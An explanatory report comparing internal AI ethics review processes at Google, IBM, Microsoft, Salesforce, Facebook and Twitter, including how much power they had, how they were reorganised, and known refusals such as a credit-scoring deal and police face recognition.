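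Documentation usually meant a model card or a data card. A model card describes how a model performs, including in fairness tests, and a data card describes where a dataset came from and how its makers tested it. For example, when researchers built a dataset from Wikipedia biographies to measure gender errors in machine translation, the reviewers examined the choice of source, the balance of men and women in the dataset, and the inclusion of people from 90 countries, and then recommended a data card.

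Google reported that in 2022 fairness consultations doubled from the previous year and reviews leading to a model or data card rose by 68%. Without the starting numbers, these increases don't show how many reviews took place. A fairness test can lead a team to fix a product, whereas a card mainly tells other people about the faults that remain and helps only if they read it and can act on it.

Some conditions changed the product. During the first internal tests, Google stopped two experimental image generators from depicting people. It later allowed people as long as no face looked photographic.

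### Was a review compulsory?

Google wrote in its 2022 post that before launch "a team then can request an AI Principles review". Its other documents use similar wording. In the 2021 update Google encouraged all employees to engage with the process, and in the 2022 update it said that teams from Search, YouTube, Ads and the Assistant had requested reviews. The pipeline in the one-page summary gave reviewers a way to find projects whose teams had not come to them. But finding a project did not necessarily mean reviewers could stop it, and the summary does not mention a penalty for a team that goes ahead without a review.

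Two Google employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary", with some exceptions, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, told Tech Brew (2022) that teams such as YouTube and Safe Search sought out reviews because they heard from customers when things went wrong, but he considered those teams the exception. His criticism is more credible because he otherwise thought the company was heading in the right direction on AI ethics.

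The company's statements and the employees' accounts fit together fairly well if the answer varied by type of work.

| Type of work | Was AI review required? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Yes | Two employees, in Insurance Journal |
| Google Cloud's products and customer deals | Yes | The same two employees |
| AI research on sensitive topics, such as biometrics, identity or children | Yes, by Gennai's team | Insurance Journal |
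| Large language models | Yes, before launch, under the ATRC's 2021 decision | Google |
| Other consumer products and features | Usually not, up to about 2022 | Employees; consistent with Google's "can request" |
| All generative AI projects | Yes, by 2023 | Google's 2023 update |

Google's AI review did not cover every project, and its general launch approvals did not fill the gap, because the launch engineers' checklist was about keeping services running. By contrast, according to Google, by 2021 a Privacy Advisory Council looked at every project for privacy concerns. A team adding AI to a consumer product might therefore have to satisfy reviewers of reliability, security and privacy, but be free to choose whether to seek an ethics review.

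By 2023, Google had made ethics reviews part of a larger pre-launch process that also included technical safety tests and the standard privacy and security reviews, according to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023*. Google compared early designs with legal requirements, expected legislation and the AI Principles. It also scored products on their readiness for release in several categories. According to Insurance Journal, a product needed 100% in some categories, such as child safety, but managers could accept less in others, including fairness. The change was still incomplete in April 2024, when Sundar Pichai told staff that the company was "standardizing launch requirements for AI-powered features".

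One argument for voluntary review is that developers may bypass a compulsory process, as Google's launch engineers knew. A team that asks for advice is also likely to be more open than one that has to submit a form, and a small group of reviewers could not have examined every feature that used machine learning. However, the teams that ask for a review are likely to be the ones already worried about harm. Google partly solved this by making review compulsory for a few risky categories, but a team with a harmful product outside those categories still did not have to ask for one.

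### How many reviews, and by whom?

Google conducted its first 100 or so reviews in 2018, and by 2022 it said it had conducted "thousands" since 2019. It also said that its central team conducted "hundreds" in 2022. In its next update, Google reported that this number had more than doubled to over 500 in 2023, which suggests that the 2022 figure was around 250 or lower. Four years at that rate would come to about 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with "thousands".

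The larger total probably includes work that the yearly figures leave out, such as reviews by the Cloud and Health committees, checks of research papers or short consultations. These totals don't show how many reviews ended in refusal.

Google's central team reviewed fewer things in all of 2022 than the company would launch in a month at its peak pace of 70 launches a week. This suggests the process was selective, although the peak rate comes from an earlier period and most launches would not have needed an AI review. A single product could go through many reviews. LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, had been through eleven by late 2022.

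In 2022 Google had more than 200 people working full-time to put responsible AI practices into effect, up from half a dozen in 2018. This work included much more than reviewing, and Google does not say how many of the 200 decided cases.

By the same year, more than 32,000 employees had been trained on the AI Principles, up from about 100 who had tried an early ethics course by December 2018. The training ranged from short courses to a two-day workshop in which a product team worked through the ethics of its own project. Only 248 people from 23 teams had done the workshop. Training mattered more at Google than it would have if reviews had been compulsory, because an engineer who had never heard of the review was unlikely to ask for one.

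### What became of the reviews after 2022

In late 2022, Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google called this a "milestone moment" that showed its governance had matured. In January 2023, Google laid off at least three people who worked on responsible AI, including the head of governance and programmes, according to Insurance Journal.

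During 2023 Google increasingly treated AI review as part of enterprise risk management, which tracks threats to a company's business. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that the risk assessment shifted too, from a model's possible effects on users to the risk it posed to Google. Google disputed this person's account in general, and its 2023 update still listed unfair bias, poor product experiences and misinformation among the harms that reviewers assessed. But compliance departments usually deal with legal and regulatory exposure, so the emphasis could have shifted even if the list of harms stayed the same.

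Google had disbanded the central Responsible Innovation team by early 2024, according to Fox Business. Its source said that the compliance office and the Trust and Safety teams had absorbed the team's work. Both were under Kent Walker, the president of global affairs. *Building for our AI future*, a note Pichai sent to staff in April 2024, partly supports this account. He wrote that Google had recently moved some responsibility teams into Trust and Safety and was moving the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. The note does not name the Responsible Innovation team or mention a disbandment.

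Pichai argued that the moves would put the teams closer to where Google builds its models and make it clearer who was accountable. That could address the former employee's complaint that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests to test something because the two had different bosses. But the moves also gave up advantages of the old team, which had received cases from all over the company, kept a common set of precedents, and did not report to the people building the models.

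In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. In the new version, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The three headings of the new principles are bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress (Google, 2025).

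Under the old list, a reviewer who concluded that a product was a weapon did not have to show that its harms outweighed its benefits, because Google had already ruled out weapons. The new text requires the reviewer to make a case about oversight, diligence and law, which a product team can answer. The old prohibitions gave reviewers rules to cite, though they were less firm than they looked. The one on overall harm already allowed for benefits, and the one on surveillance took years to interpret.

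Google now reviews models separately from the products that use them. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Products go through the company's launch system and central expert risk reviews, and some also go before forums for particular kinds of product. Richardson and King (2026), the vice presidents of Trust and Safety and of responsibility at Google DeepMind, announced the report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. Pichai had moved the responsibility teams to Trust and Safety and Google DeepMind.

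On paper, this is a more reliable check on launches than the 2022 process. Google now says that its AI launches undergo expert review, whereas it used to say that teams could request one, and the DeepMind forum has explicit power to approve a model. The report gives much less detail about how a case proceeds than the earlier updates, which explained how reviewers rated risk and used precedent. It concentrates on tests and safeguards, such as the more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which a specialist team tried to make Google's systems produce harmful content. Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, a policy page, describes responsible deployment as a process that runs from early research to monitoring after launch.

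An AGI Futures Council, made up of members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, is now at the top. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks. The council makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities, unlike the ATRC, which decided cases.

In August 2026 Google was preparing to move the reviewers again. It planned to transfer an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The transfer would partly reverse Pichai's 2024 reasoning that such teams should be near the models. It would also bring the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work, and some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers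 in new models.

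## How did IBM, Facebook and other companies differ?

IBM, like Google and Microsoft, had a committee that could turn work down. Salesforce relied mainly on rules about what customers could do with its software. Facebook and Twitter employed researchers who could measure a product's faults but had no evident power to hold it back. Most of what is known about IBM and Salesforce comes from their own staff, while the fullest account of Facebook's team is by a journalist who relied partly on anonymous employees.

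### IBM's board of department heads

Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist, joined IBM in 2015 to lead its work on AI ethics and began by gathering 40 colleagues, according to Fortune (2021). The group published a paper in which IBM promised to set up an internal board to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" its use of AI. The quotation comes from *Responsible Use of Technology*, a summary by Ganapini (2021), a researcher who was then working with Rossi's team.

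In Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), Rossi said that IBM's board was at first mostly a place for discussion and for learning what other departments were doing. IBM later restructured it so that it could make decisions and have people adopt them. This change may be why Reuters dates the board to 2018, while IBM (2024) gives 2019.

By 2021 the board had about 20 members, all department leaders, according to Euronews. Rossi chaired it with Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer. The members came from research, products, marketing, legal and the other divisions, and Rossi said IBM wanted the top people because they could carry out the board's decisions in their own divisions. A reviewer at Google might have to persuade a product team that reported to someone else, while IBM's board included the leaders those teams reported to. But the members, like those of Google's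 executive council, also had their own divisions' business to think about.

An IBM team that wanted to sell a client something risky had to speak to a focal point, an employee who represented the board in that business unit. The focal point could settle the matter or, if the risk seemed high enough, send it to the board. The board could approve the deal, approve it with restrictions written into the client's contract, or refuse it, as it did with a request for fever-screening software. Rossi said the board could refuse a deal because the technology was not good enough, the use was wrong, or the client's values did not fit IBM's.

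This rule was stronger than Google's, under which teams "can request" a review. But the focal points did most of the filtering, and they worked with the units whose deals they were checking. IBM had more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries, according to *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021), so a board of 20 could hear only a small fraction of the cases. If a focal point misjudged a deal, the board might never learn of it. In its five-year review, IBM reports training more than 600 suppliers in technology ethics but does not say how many cases the board heard or refused.

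IBM says its Policy Advisory Committee, a group of senior executives, oversees the board and helps set the company's tolerance for risk. The committee could presumably overrule the board.

The board's influence seems to have gone beyond individual deals. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the board was "central" to IBM's decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. She was also urging other companies to set up such boards, so she had a reason to present IBM's favorably.

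The board still exists as the Responsible Technology Board, and it now also covers other new technologies, such as quantum computing. Montgomery left for General Motors in 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported. Betsy Greytok now chairs the board with Rossi. IBM has also made AI review part of a wider compliance programme that grew out of its privacy checks.

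### Salesforce's rules for customers

Salesforce sells online software that organisations use to deal with their customers. Its ethics office, like Google's review process, followed a staff protest over a government contract. In June 2018, while the US government was separating children from their parents at the border, employees wrote an open letter to the chief executive, Marc Benioff. They wanted Salesforce to re-examine its contract with US Customs and Border Protection and speak out against the separations.

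The following month Benioff announced an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. The fullest account of it is the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a case study that two Salesforce employees helped write. According to it, Benioff wanted to avoid playing "ethics whack-a-mole" with one controversy after another. The case study does not mention any change to the border contract.

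Paula Goldman, who came from the investment firm Omidyar Network, was running the office by the end of 2018. It began inside Salesforce's Office of Equality and later moved to the product organisation, where it could influence design more directly. By 2021 it had absorbed an ethical AI group that Kathy Baxter, a Salesforce researcher, had been building since 2016.

The office's first questions were about what customers could do with the software. An employee could raise a concern by email, on an internal chat channel or through a confidential portal. If no existing policy covered it, the office looked into how directly Salesforce's technology contributed to the harm, how much any action would help, how the law applied and what other technology companies were doing. Its staff took a recommendation to part of an advisory council of executives, front-line employees and outside experts. That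 group usually discussed the recommendation several times before senior executives made the final decision.

Salesforce added approved rules to its acceptable use policy, which governs how customers may use its services. For example, customers may not use the platform to sell assault weapons online to individuals.

Salesforce made rules for whole products instead of judging customers one at a time. This approach treats customers alike and tells them in advance what is prohibited, but a harmful use can continue until somebody notices it and the company writes a rule. Some rules are also much easier to enforce than others. Anyone can look at an online gun shop, but a customer scores its own applicants privately. *Salesforce unveils updated AI acceptable use policy* (Tech Newsday, 2023) reports that in August 2023 Salesforce barred customers from using its AI for predictive profiling of protected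 categories and for automated decisions with legal consequences. A supplier could easily miss either use.

The office had less formal control over Salesforce's own products. It encouraged product leaders to add ethical goals to their planning documents, which everyone in the company could read. A leader might promise to submit a new feature for an ethics review, or to publish a model card when an AI model went on general sale. These promises put some pressure on the teams that made them, but the World Economic Forum's account does not describe a general requirement to pass a review. The office hoped that teams with doubts would consult it.

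Some of the office's work ended up in Salesforce's software. One marketing tool warns customers when they are about to use a field that could introduce bias, such as age, race or postcode. The office is still running, and Salesforce's *Ethical & Humane Use of Technology* lists its main areas of work as responsible AI, customer policy and accessible design.

### Facebook's team without a gate

Facebook's team was supposed to become much stronger. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review article, covers the team's history and draws on interviews with its leader, company executives, and current and former employees.

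In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team to study how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero had led the group that spread machine learning through Facebook's products. His team, the Society and AI Lab, began in April with five people. In 2020 it merged with a group working on data privacy to form Responsible AI.

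The founders planned to write guidelines for product teams first. They hoped eventually to become the central hub for evaluating AI projects and stopping any that broke the guidelines. But former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow, and the team never carried out many of its ideas.

In September 2018, as Donald Trump and other Republicans were accusing social networks of bias against conservatives, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation. The team received more money and staff, and bias in AI became its top priority.

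The main result was Fairness Flow, a tool that compares how accurate a model is for different groups of people. An engineer could use it to check whether a speech recogniser was as accurate for one accent as for another. It offered four definitions of fairness, because a model can satisfy one and fail another. But Hao found that the tests were still "largely optional" in March 2021. None of the teams working directly on the news feed, advertising or other products had to run them, and nobody enforced the guidance on which definition to use.

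Facebook had checks that could stop a model's release, but people outside its responsible-AI team controlled them. Engineers tried out each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if engagement (likes, comments and shares) fell too far. A former researcher told Hao that staff under Joel Kaplan, the head of global policy, blocked misinformation detectors that affected conservatives more than liberals. One had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

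The Responsible AI team later wrote guidance that took the opposite view of fairness. Suppose conservative users post 60 false stories in a day and liberal users post 30, and a detector catches 90% of false stories without flagging any true ones. It flags 54 conservative posts and 27 liberal ones. Under the team's guidance this is fair, because the side that posts more falsehoods should have more posts flagged. Under the reading that Hao attributes to Kaplan's staff, the detector could flag no more than 27 conservative posts, so it would catch at most 45% of the false stories from conservatives, compared with 90% of those from liberals.

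A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern and said the press had mischaracterised individual cases. Many of the incidents also happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so the policy staff were not necessarily defying existing guidance.

Hao's main criticism was that the Responsible AI team never had a mandate to work on how Facebook's recommendations spread misinformation and polarised users. The company had known about the problem for years. In 2016, one of its researchers calculated that its recommendation tools accounted for 64% of joins to extremist groups.

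Facebook replied that several specialist teams shared this work. Quiñonero said that his team could not study everything, which is reasonable for a team that began with five people. But Hao went through the company's full list of related projects and found no team with a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. Spreading the work among product teams is a poor substitute for that mandate, because those teams are paid to increase engagement.

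Hao's explanation of Facebook's motives is harder to prove. She argues that the company concentrated on bias to protect its growth and avoid regulation. Facebook said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". The timing of Zuckerberg's meeting supports Hao's explanation, but Facebook had good reasons to work on bias anyway. It had thousands of models in use and had tested almost none of them for bias, and a few months later the US housing department accused it of discriminating in how it showed housing advertisements.

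In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, moved its Responsible AI staff closer to its product groups, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023). That September it disbanded a separate Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers and reassigned most of them to product teams. In March 2023 the director of Responsible AI said the work was still a priority. Meta broke up the Responsible AI team in November 2023, and most of its members went to the group building generative AI products.

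### Twitter and Amazon

Twitter's ethics team was unusual because it published unflattering findings about the company's own algorithms. In 2021 its researchers tested the software that cropped photos for the feed and found that it slightly favoured women over men and white people over Black people. Twitter then stopped cropping most photos automatically. Later that year the company's researchers reported that its home timeline amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of the seven countries they studied.

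Outsiders could examine and dispute the results of these audits, unlike IBM's and Google's private decisions. But an audit usually finds a fault after people have started using the product, and the company can decide not to fix it. Bove describes the team's research but does not mention any power to approve launches.

Elon Musk cut the team in November 2022, less than a week after becoming chief executive. Its members had expected this and, according to a Wired account that Bove cites, rushed to publish months of research before he took over. Former employees said they had also been working on new research into political bias.

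It is unclear whether Amazon had a comparable company-wide review before 2023. Bove mentions only an ethical AI unit that Amazon laid off in March 2023 at Twitch, its live-streaming service. A unit in one subsidiary is weak evidence either way about the rest of Amazon. In June 2020 Amazon barred police from using its face recognition software for a year, but executives can make a rule like that without a standing review body.

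### One product under three arrangements

The rental tool described at the start, which ranks applicants with foreign surnames too low, would face different obstacles depending on where a company placed its ethics staff.

| Arrangement | What could happen to the tool | How the harm could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Central gate, as at IBM | The board refuses the deal or writes limits into the landlord's contract | The focal point thinks the risk is too low to refer |
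| Rules for customers, as at Salesforce | Landlords can buy the tool but must not let it reject people automatically | A landlord breaks the rule and the supplier does not find out |
| Research team with no gate, as at Facebook and Twitter | Researchers measure the gap between groups and report it | The product team ignores the result or never asks for the test |

A company can combine these arrangements. IBM's contract limits are rules for a single customer, and its researchers also published a fairness toolkit, much as Facebook's built Fairness Flow. The combination is useful because the board can't judge the deal until somebody measures the gap between applicants, and the researchers need somebody with the authority to act on what they find.

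The arrangements also differed in how long they lasted. IBM's board and Salesforce's office have survived, while Meta and Twitter got rid of their teams. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI when it cut a separate ethics team that advised product groups. One likely reason is that a company can cut a research team without changing how it launches products, but if it removes a required review, it has to decide who else will approve difficult cases. But IBM and Salesforce also sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for assurances about AI before they sign a contract, whereas Facebook's and Twitter's users had no such contract to negotiate. Twitter also cut its team while Musk was eliminating thousands of jobs there.

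## What did the reviews stop, restrict or let through?

Reviewers at Google, Microsoft and IBM turned down paying customers and held back technology that the companies could have sold. But few cases are known, and almost all the accounts come from the people who ran the reviews. Microsoft and Google publish how many cases they reviewed but not how many they refused, so it is hard to tell how strict the reviewers were.

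Several of the refusals became public in 2021, when the heads of AI ethics at the three companies described them to Reuters. Microsoft (2021) had already written about one of its own in a January post on its programme. Microsoft's online training unit *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes another, and Google disclosed another decision, about fake faces, in a summary of its work that year. None of these accounts names the customer that was refused, so outsiders cannot easily ask for the customer's version of events.

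| Proposal | Review body and time taken | Outcome | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: a general face recognition service for developers | Cloud's product committee, then the executive council; 2018 | Hold | Open questions about technology and policy | Google |
| Microsoft: live face recognition on Californian police cameras | Sensitive Uses review; by 2018 | Refusal | Too unreliable on patrol; laws needed first | Microsoft |
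| Microsoft: face recognition at traffic stops and in prisons | Aether's Sensitive Uses group; no date | No support for traffic stops; a trial in prisons, with safeguards | Errors on patrol could lead to wrongful arrests | Microsoft |
| IBM: detecting fevers and face coverings | AI ethics board; early in the Covid-19 pandemic | Refusal | Manual checks would do, with less intrusion | Euronews |
| Google: new services that read emotions | Executive council; 2020 | Hold | Expressions mean different things in different cultures | Euronews |
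| Google: AI to help a financial firm choose borrowers | Cloud's deal committee; some weeks, to October 2020 | Refusal, then a pause on all such deals | Could repeat past discrimination | Euronews, Google |
| Microsoft: Custom Neural Voice, which copies voices | Sensitive Uses panel; over two years, to February 2021 | Release with limits | Useful, but open to impersonation | Euronews, Microsoft |
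| Google: models that generate photorealistic faces | AI Principles reviewers; 2020 or 2021 | No public release | Deepfakes | Google |
| Microsoft: face services already on sale | Check against the Responsible AI Standard; June 2022 | Narrower access; no more emotion inference | Misuse, weak science, privacy | Microsoft |

### The lending deal

In September 2020 a financial services company asked Google Cloud to help it decide whom to lend to. Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. Its deal committee, which had about 20 members according to Euronews, voted unanimously against the project in October.

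The committee objected that the system would have to learn from past lending decisions and could repeat old discrimination, just as the rental tool could by learning from landlords' past choices. Deleting race from the data doesn't reliably prevent this, because a postcode can stand in for race.

According to Google, credit had been a known area of concern since 2017. Cloud's product committee had considered building a credit product in 2019, decided against it, and confirmed that decision in the middle of 2020. So when the financial firm approached Google in September, the reviewers had a precedent to apply. Google says the committee needed full agreement to make a decision, so the unanimous vote may reflect that rule more than how strongly the members felt.

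The deal committee reviewed several credit proposals in 2020 and decided not to pursue "many" of them. Google doesn't say what happened to the rest. The policy that followed paused all custom work of this kind. The committee told the sales team that Cloud still aimed to build credit tools once research on unfair bias had advanced enough.

Even so, this is probably the most impressive refusal in the table. Google had relevant expertise, a willing customer and a potentially large market, and the pause was still in place more than a year later.

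### Faces and emotions

More of the known cases involve face recognition than any other technology. In 2018 Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed that the company not offer a general face recognition service, which developers could have built into almost any app or camera. The executive council agreed and told the team to work on something narrower. Nextgov's *Google Created a ‘Responsible Innovation Team’* reported the decision that December and called the hold temporary. With the council's approval, Google has since released a tool that recognises celebrities, which is much less useful for identifying an ordinary person in a crowd.

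At about the same time, Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted to run live face recognition on officers' body cameras and patrol cars' dashboard cameras. Microsoft judged this premature because the software would have to work in uncontrolled surroundings and because society had not yet settled what the law should allow.

Using cameras on patrol to check drivers against a list of wanted people can produce mostly false alerts, because few drivers are on the list. Suppose the cameras scan 10,000 drivers, 10 of whom are wanted. If the software wrongly flags 1% of the others, it flags about 100 innocent drivers and at most 10 wanted ones, so at least nine in ten alerts are false. If the software also makes more errors on women and minorities, as studies that Microsoft cites have found, people in those groups will be mistakenly stopped more often.

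Microsoft's training unit describes a law enforcement agency that wanted to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Aether's Sensitive Uses group decided each request separately. It would not support the use at traffic stops. It supported a trial system for the prisons, on condition that people kept control of it, staff had training, the agency and Microsoft exchanged feedback, and the agency came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

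The distinction makes technical sense because a prison can control the lighting and compare each face with a photograph it already holds, and a guard can resolve a mismatch on the spot. But prisoners can hardly refuse, and the unit doesn't discuss that.

This may be the California case again, since both accounts involve police patrols and Microsoft calls the idea premature in both. However, in the training unit, the Office of Responsible AI and a Responsible AI Champ work on the request, and neither existed in 2018. Either the request came later, or Microsoft has retold an old case using its newer procedure. In the California account Microsoft turned the deal down, while in the training unit the customer decided not to go ahead after Microsoft explained its concerns. Anyone counting refusals from accounts like these could count one decision twice, or miss a refusal because the company describes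 it as the customer's choice.

Early in the pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's review board refused, concluding that people could do the checks by hand and that this would be less intrusive, since no photographs would end up in an AI database. A sales team would have little reason to make that argument. The refusal probably cost IBM little in the long run, because the company announced about six months later that it was giving up its face recognition service.

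Google and Microsoft also backed away from software that infers emotions from faces, Google in 2020 and Microsoft in 2022. Google's executive council held back new services of this kind, but the hold did not cover a 2015 service with much the same problem, which sorted photographs of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. It stayed on the market, and Google Cloud's reviewers did not place it under review until 2021.

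In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features of its face service that customers were already using to infer emotional states and attributes such as gender, age, hair and makeup. Microsoft pointed out that experts disagree about how to define emotions and doubt that such inferences hold across regions and groups of people. These objections could have been raised before the features went on sale. Microsoft retired the features to comply with the Responsible AI Standard, which requires teams to show that a system is fit for its purpose.

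Microsoft ruled out only "open-ended" access to emotion inference, which leaves room for particular uses that it approves. It also restricted the rest of the face service to a list of acceptable uses and to customers and partners whose accounts it manages directly, with a transition period for existing customers.

### Custom Neural Voice, and holds that did not last

Custom Neural Voice had the longest known review of any case in the table. The software can produce a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's. It could help people with impaired speech, but it could also be used to fake a politician's statements. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith, the company's president, before Microsoft released it fully in February 2021.

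The restrictions are meant to prevent impersonation. Microsoft limits who can buy the service, and a team that includes trained Champs must approve each purchase. Microsoft also verifies that the speaker has consented, and technical controls are meant to ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice. A fraudster who has only recordings of a politician should therefore be unable to use the service to copy the politician's voice. Companies that got access include AT&T, which used the service for a Bugs Bunny attraction in a shop, and the insurer Progressive, which used it for Flo, the character in its advertisements.

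This is a good example of how a review can restrict a product without blocking it. The phrase "fully released" suggests that some customers had the software earlier, so the debate may not have kept it off the market for the full two years. The controls apply only to Microsoft's own customers.

In 2021 Google reported that its reviewers had decided not to release models that generate photorealistic faces, because of the risk of deepfakes. In 2022 the company also withheld Imagen, an experimental image generator, from the public. Google said internal tests had found that Imagen tended to generate images of people with lighter skin and to portray professions according to Western gender stereotypes.

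Staff who tried Google's image generators early on were disappointed that they could not make pictures of people, especially as other companies' models allowed it. By 2023 the reviewers were weighing the risk of deepfakes against the benefits to small businesses and creators. Google decided to make photorealistic images of people available, with filters and strict testing. Its safeguards had improved and its rivals had shown that they would not wait, but it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decision.

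### What got through

Companies rarely announce that their reviewers approved something harmful, so bad approvals are harder to find than refusals. One of the few failures that a company has described itself involved Microsoft's speech recognition. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft found that its own tests before release had not covered enough of the variety in people's speech. It then brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more data.

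Microsoft doesn't say whether any review body had examined the transcription tool. The tool may not have seemed to need review, since it looks harmless compared with police cameras. A process that sends reviewers only the cases that look sensitive will miss faults in products that look routine.

Google knowingly took a similar risk in 2021 when it launched DermAssist, a tool that helps people understand skin conditions. Early experiments had gone well across participants' self-reported ethnic groups, but Google acknowledged that it needed to learn more about how the tool performed on the darkest and lightest skin. The launch could be defensible if the tool helped many people and warned those it might not help. In its account, Google doesn't give the reviewers' reasoning or confirm that they considered this gap in the evidence.

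### The missing totals

Microsoft has published the better series of case counts. Its Sensitive Uses team handled more than 200 cases between July 2019 and January 2021, or about 11 a month. Cases rose after March 2020 as customers looked for ways to use AI against Covid-19. By its 2024 report, Microsoft had reported more than 900 submissions, including 300 in 2023, or 25 a month. Its latest figures average about 38 a month for the year to June 2026.

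These figures show that the team's workload grew, but not what it decided. Microsoft has said more than once that it has declined to build or deploy particular applications, but it has not said how many. Its most recent such statement before 2024 was in a report covered by Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. The figures don't cover the California refusal, which Microsoft dates to 2018, before the count begins. It is also unclear what counts as one submission, since the police agency in the training unit approached Microsoft once, and that led to three use cases and two different outcomes.

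Google came closest to giving a count in December 2018, after about 100 reviews. Business Insider quoted it as saying it had held off "in a small number of product use-cases", and Google gave general face recognition as an example. In later updates, Google says that the majority of reviews end in approval, but it gives no percentage and no number for non-approvals.

An exact number of refusals would not show how strict a company was. One company could be stricter than another even if each announced five refusals and an outsider who could see every case would have refused all five as well.

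| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 50 | 1,000 |
| Refusals | 5 | 5 |
| Share refused | 10% | 0.5% |
| Proposals that deserved refusal | 20 | 5 |
| Bad proposals that got through | 15 | 0 |

Suppose Company A refuses 10% of proposals but approves three quarters of its bad ones, while Company B refuses 0.5% and stops all of its bad ones. The companies would look equally strict from their announcements alone, and Company A would look 20 times stricter if both published their totals. An independent reviewer would have to re-examine a sample of approved proposals to discover how many bad ones each company let through.

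A company with clear rules may have a low refusal rate because its staff don't submit proposals that would break them. The rate would also be low if teams avoided the reviewers. An auditor couldn't tell which was true from the number of reviewed cases, and would need to look at products that never went to review.

Only some refusals have been made public, and it isn't obvious how this skews the picture. Companies have a reason to publicise refusals that make them look principled, but they also have reasons to keep others quiet, such as protecting a customer's confidentiality or a product they may want to revive. The true number could be much higher than the handful that are known.

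Critics told Reuters that the review process was too private. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said that ethics committees might be the best solution if they became transparent and independent, but thought this unrealistic and preferred external oversight. The lack of published totals supports the complaint about transparency, since a company could release the number of approvals, conditional approvals and refusals each year without identifying any customers.

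### Did the refusals touch the main business?

No review is known to have stopped a change to Google's search engine or advertising, or to Microsoft's Windows or Office. Most of the refused projects were for a single customer, such as the lending tool and the police cameras, or were services not yet on sale, such as Google's general face recognition. Microsoft's changes to its face service came closest to restricting an established product, and they affected one part of a large cloud business.

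This pattern has innocent explanations. A custom project is easy to refuse because the reviewers know who wants it and why, and little work has gone into it. A search engine changes in many small steps, so the question of whether it should exist may never come up. Google also required Cloud to send its deals to reviewers, while most consumer teams could choose whether to seek review, so one would expect more refusals of Cloud deals even if Cloud's products were no worse.

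Search, Ads and YouTube were among the teams that asked for reviews, but the case studies Google published for 2022 include two image generators, a dataset for testing translations and a scale of skin tones, none of which is close to the core of the advertising business. Reviewers may also have demanded changes to products closer to that core, and Google may have considered those changes too sensitive to publish.

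Refusing a project could mean giving up revenue, as with the market Google expected for credit scoring. Since 2022, Microsoft's reviewers have also examined more prominent products, including several versions of its Copilot assistant. In those published cases, they asked for changes and the products went ahead.

### Would the companies have refused anyway?

The companies might have made some of these decisions without any review body, possibly because of the law. Lending discrimination was already illegal in the United States, so a biased scoring tool could have caused legal trouble for the bank and perhaps for Google. But Google expected credit scoring to become a large market, so it evidently thought that somebody could sell it lawfully. The European Commission did not propose its AI Act until April 2021, after most of the refusals.

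Companies may also have been waiting for laws that did not exist yet. Bill Foster, a US congressman who has held hearings on biased algorithms, told Reuters that technology firms might deliberately stay out of some sensitive areas until there were clear rules. Microsoft's reasons for refusing the Californian police are consistent with this. Waiting can be sensible, but it is a weaker commitment than a permanent refusal, because the company may take on the work as soon as the law permits it.

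Reputation is a stronger rival explanation. After the Maven protests, any large technology company could see that a contract to put face recognition on police cameras might harm its reputation. But companies under similar pressure acted at different times, which suggests that publicity alone didn't decide the matter. Amazon let police use its face recognition until June 2020, about two years after Microsoft refused the Californian department. Google held back general face recognition in 2018, whereas Microsoft kept selling its face service and tightened access only in 2022.

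These differences suggest that decisions inside each company mattered, but they don't prove that the reviewers were responsible, because the companies also had different executives, customers and commercial plans. Microsoft's record also shows the limits of judging one deal at a time, since it refused to sell to a police force but kept selling the underlying technology fairly widely.

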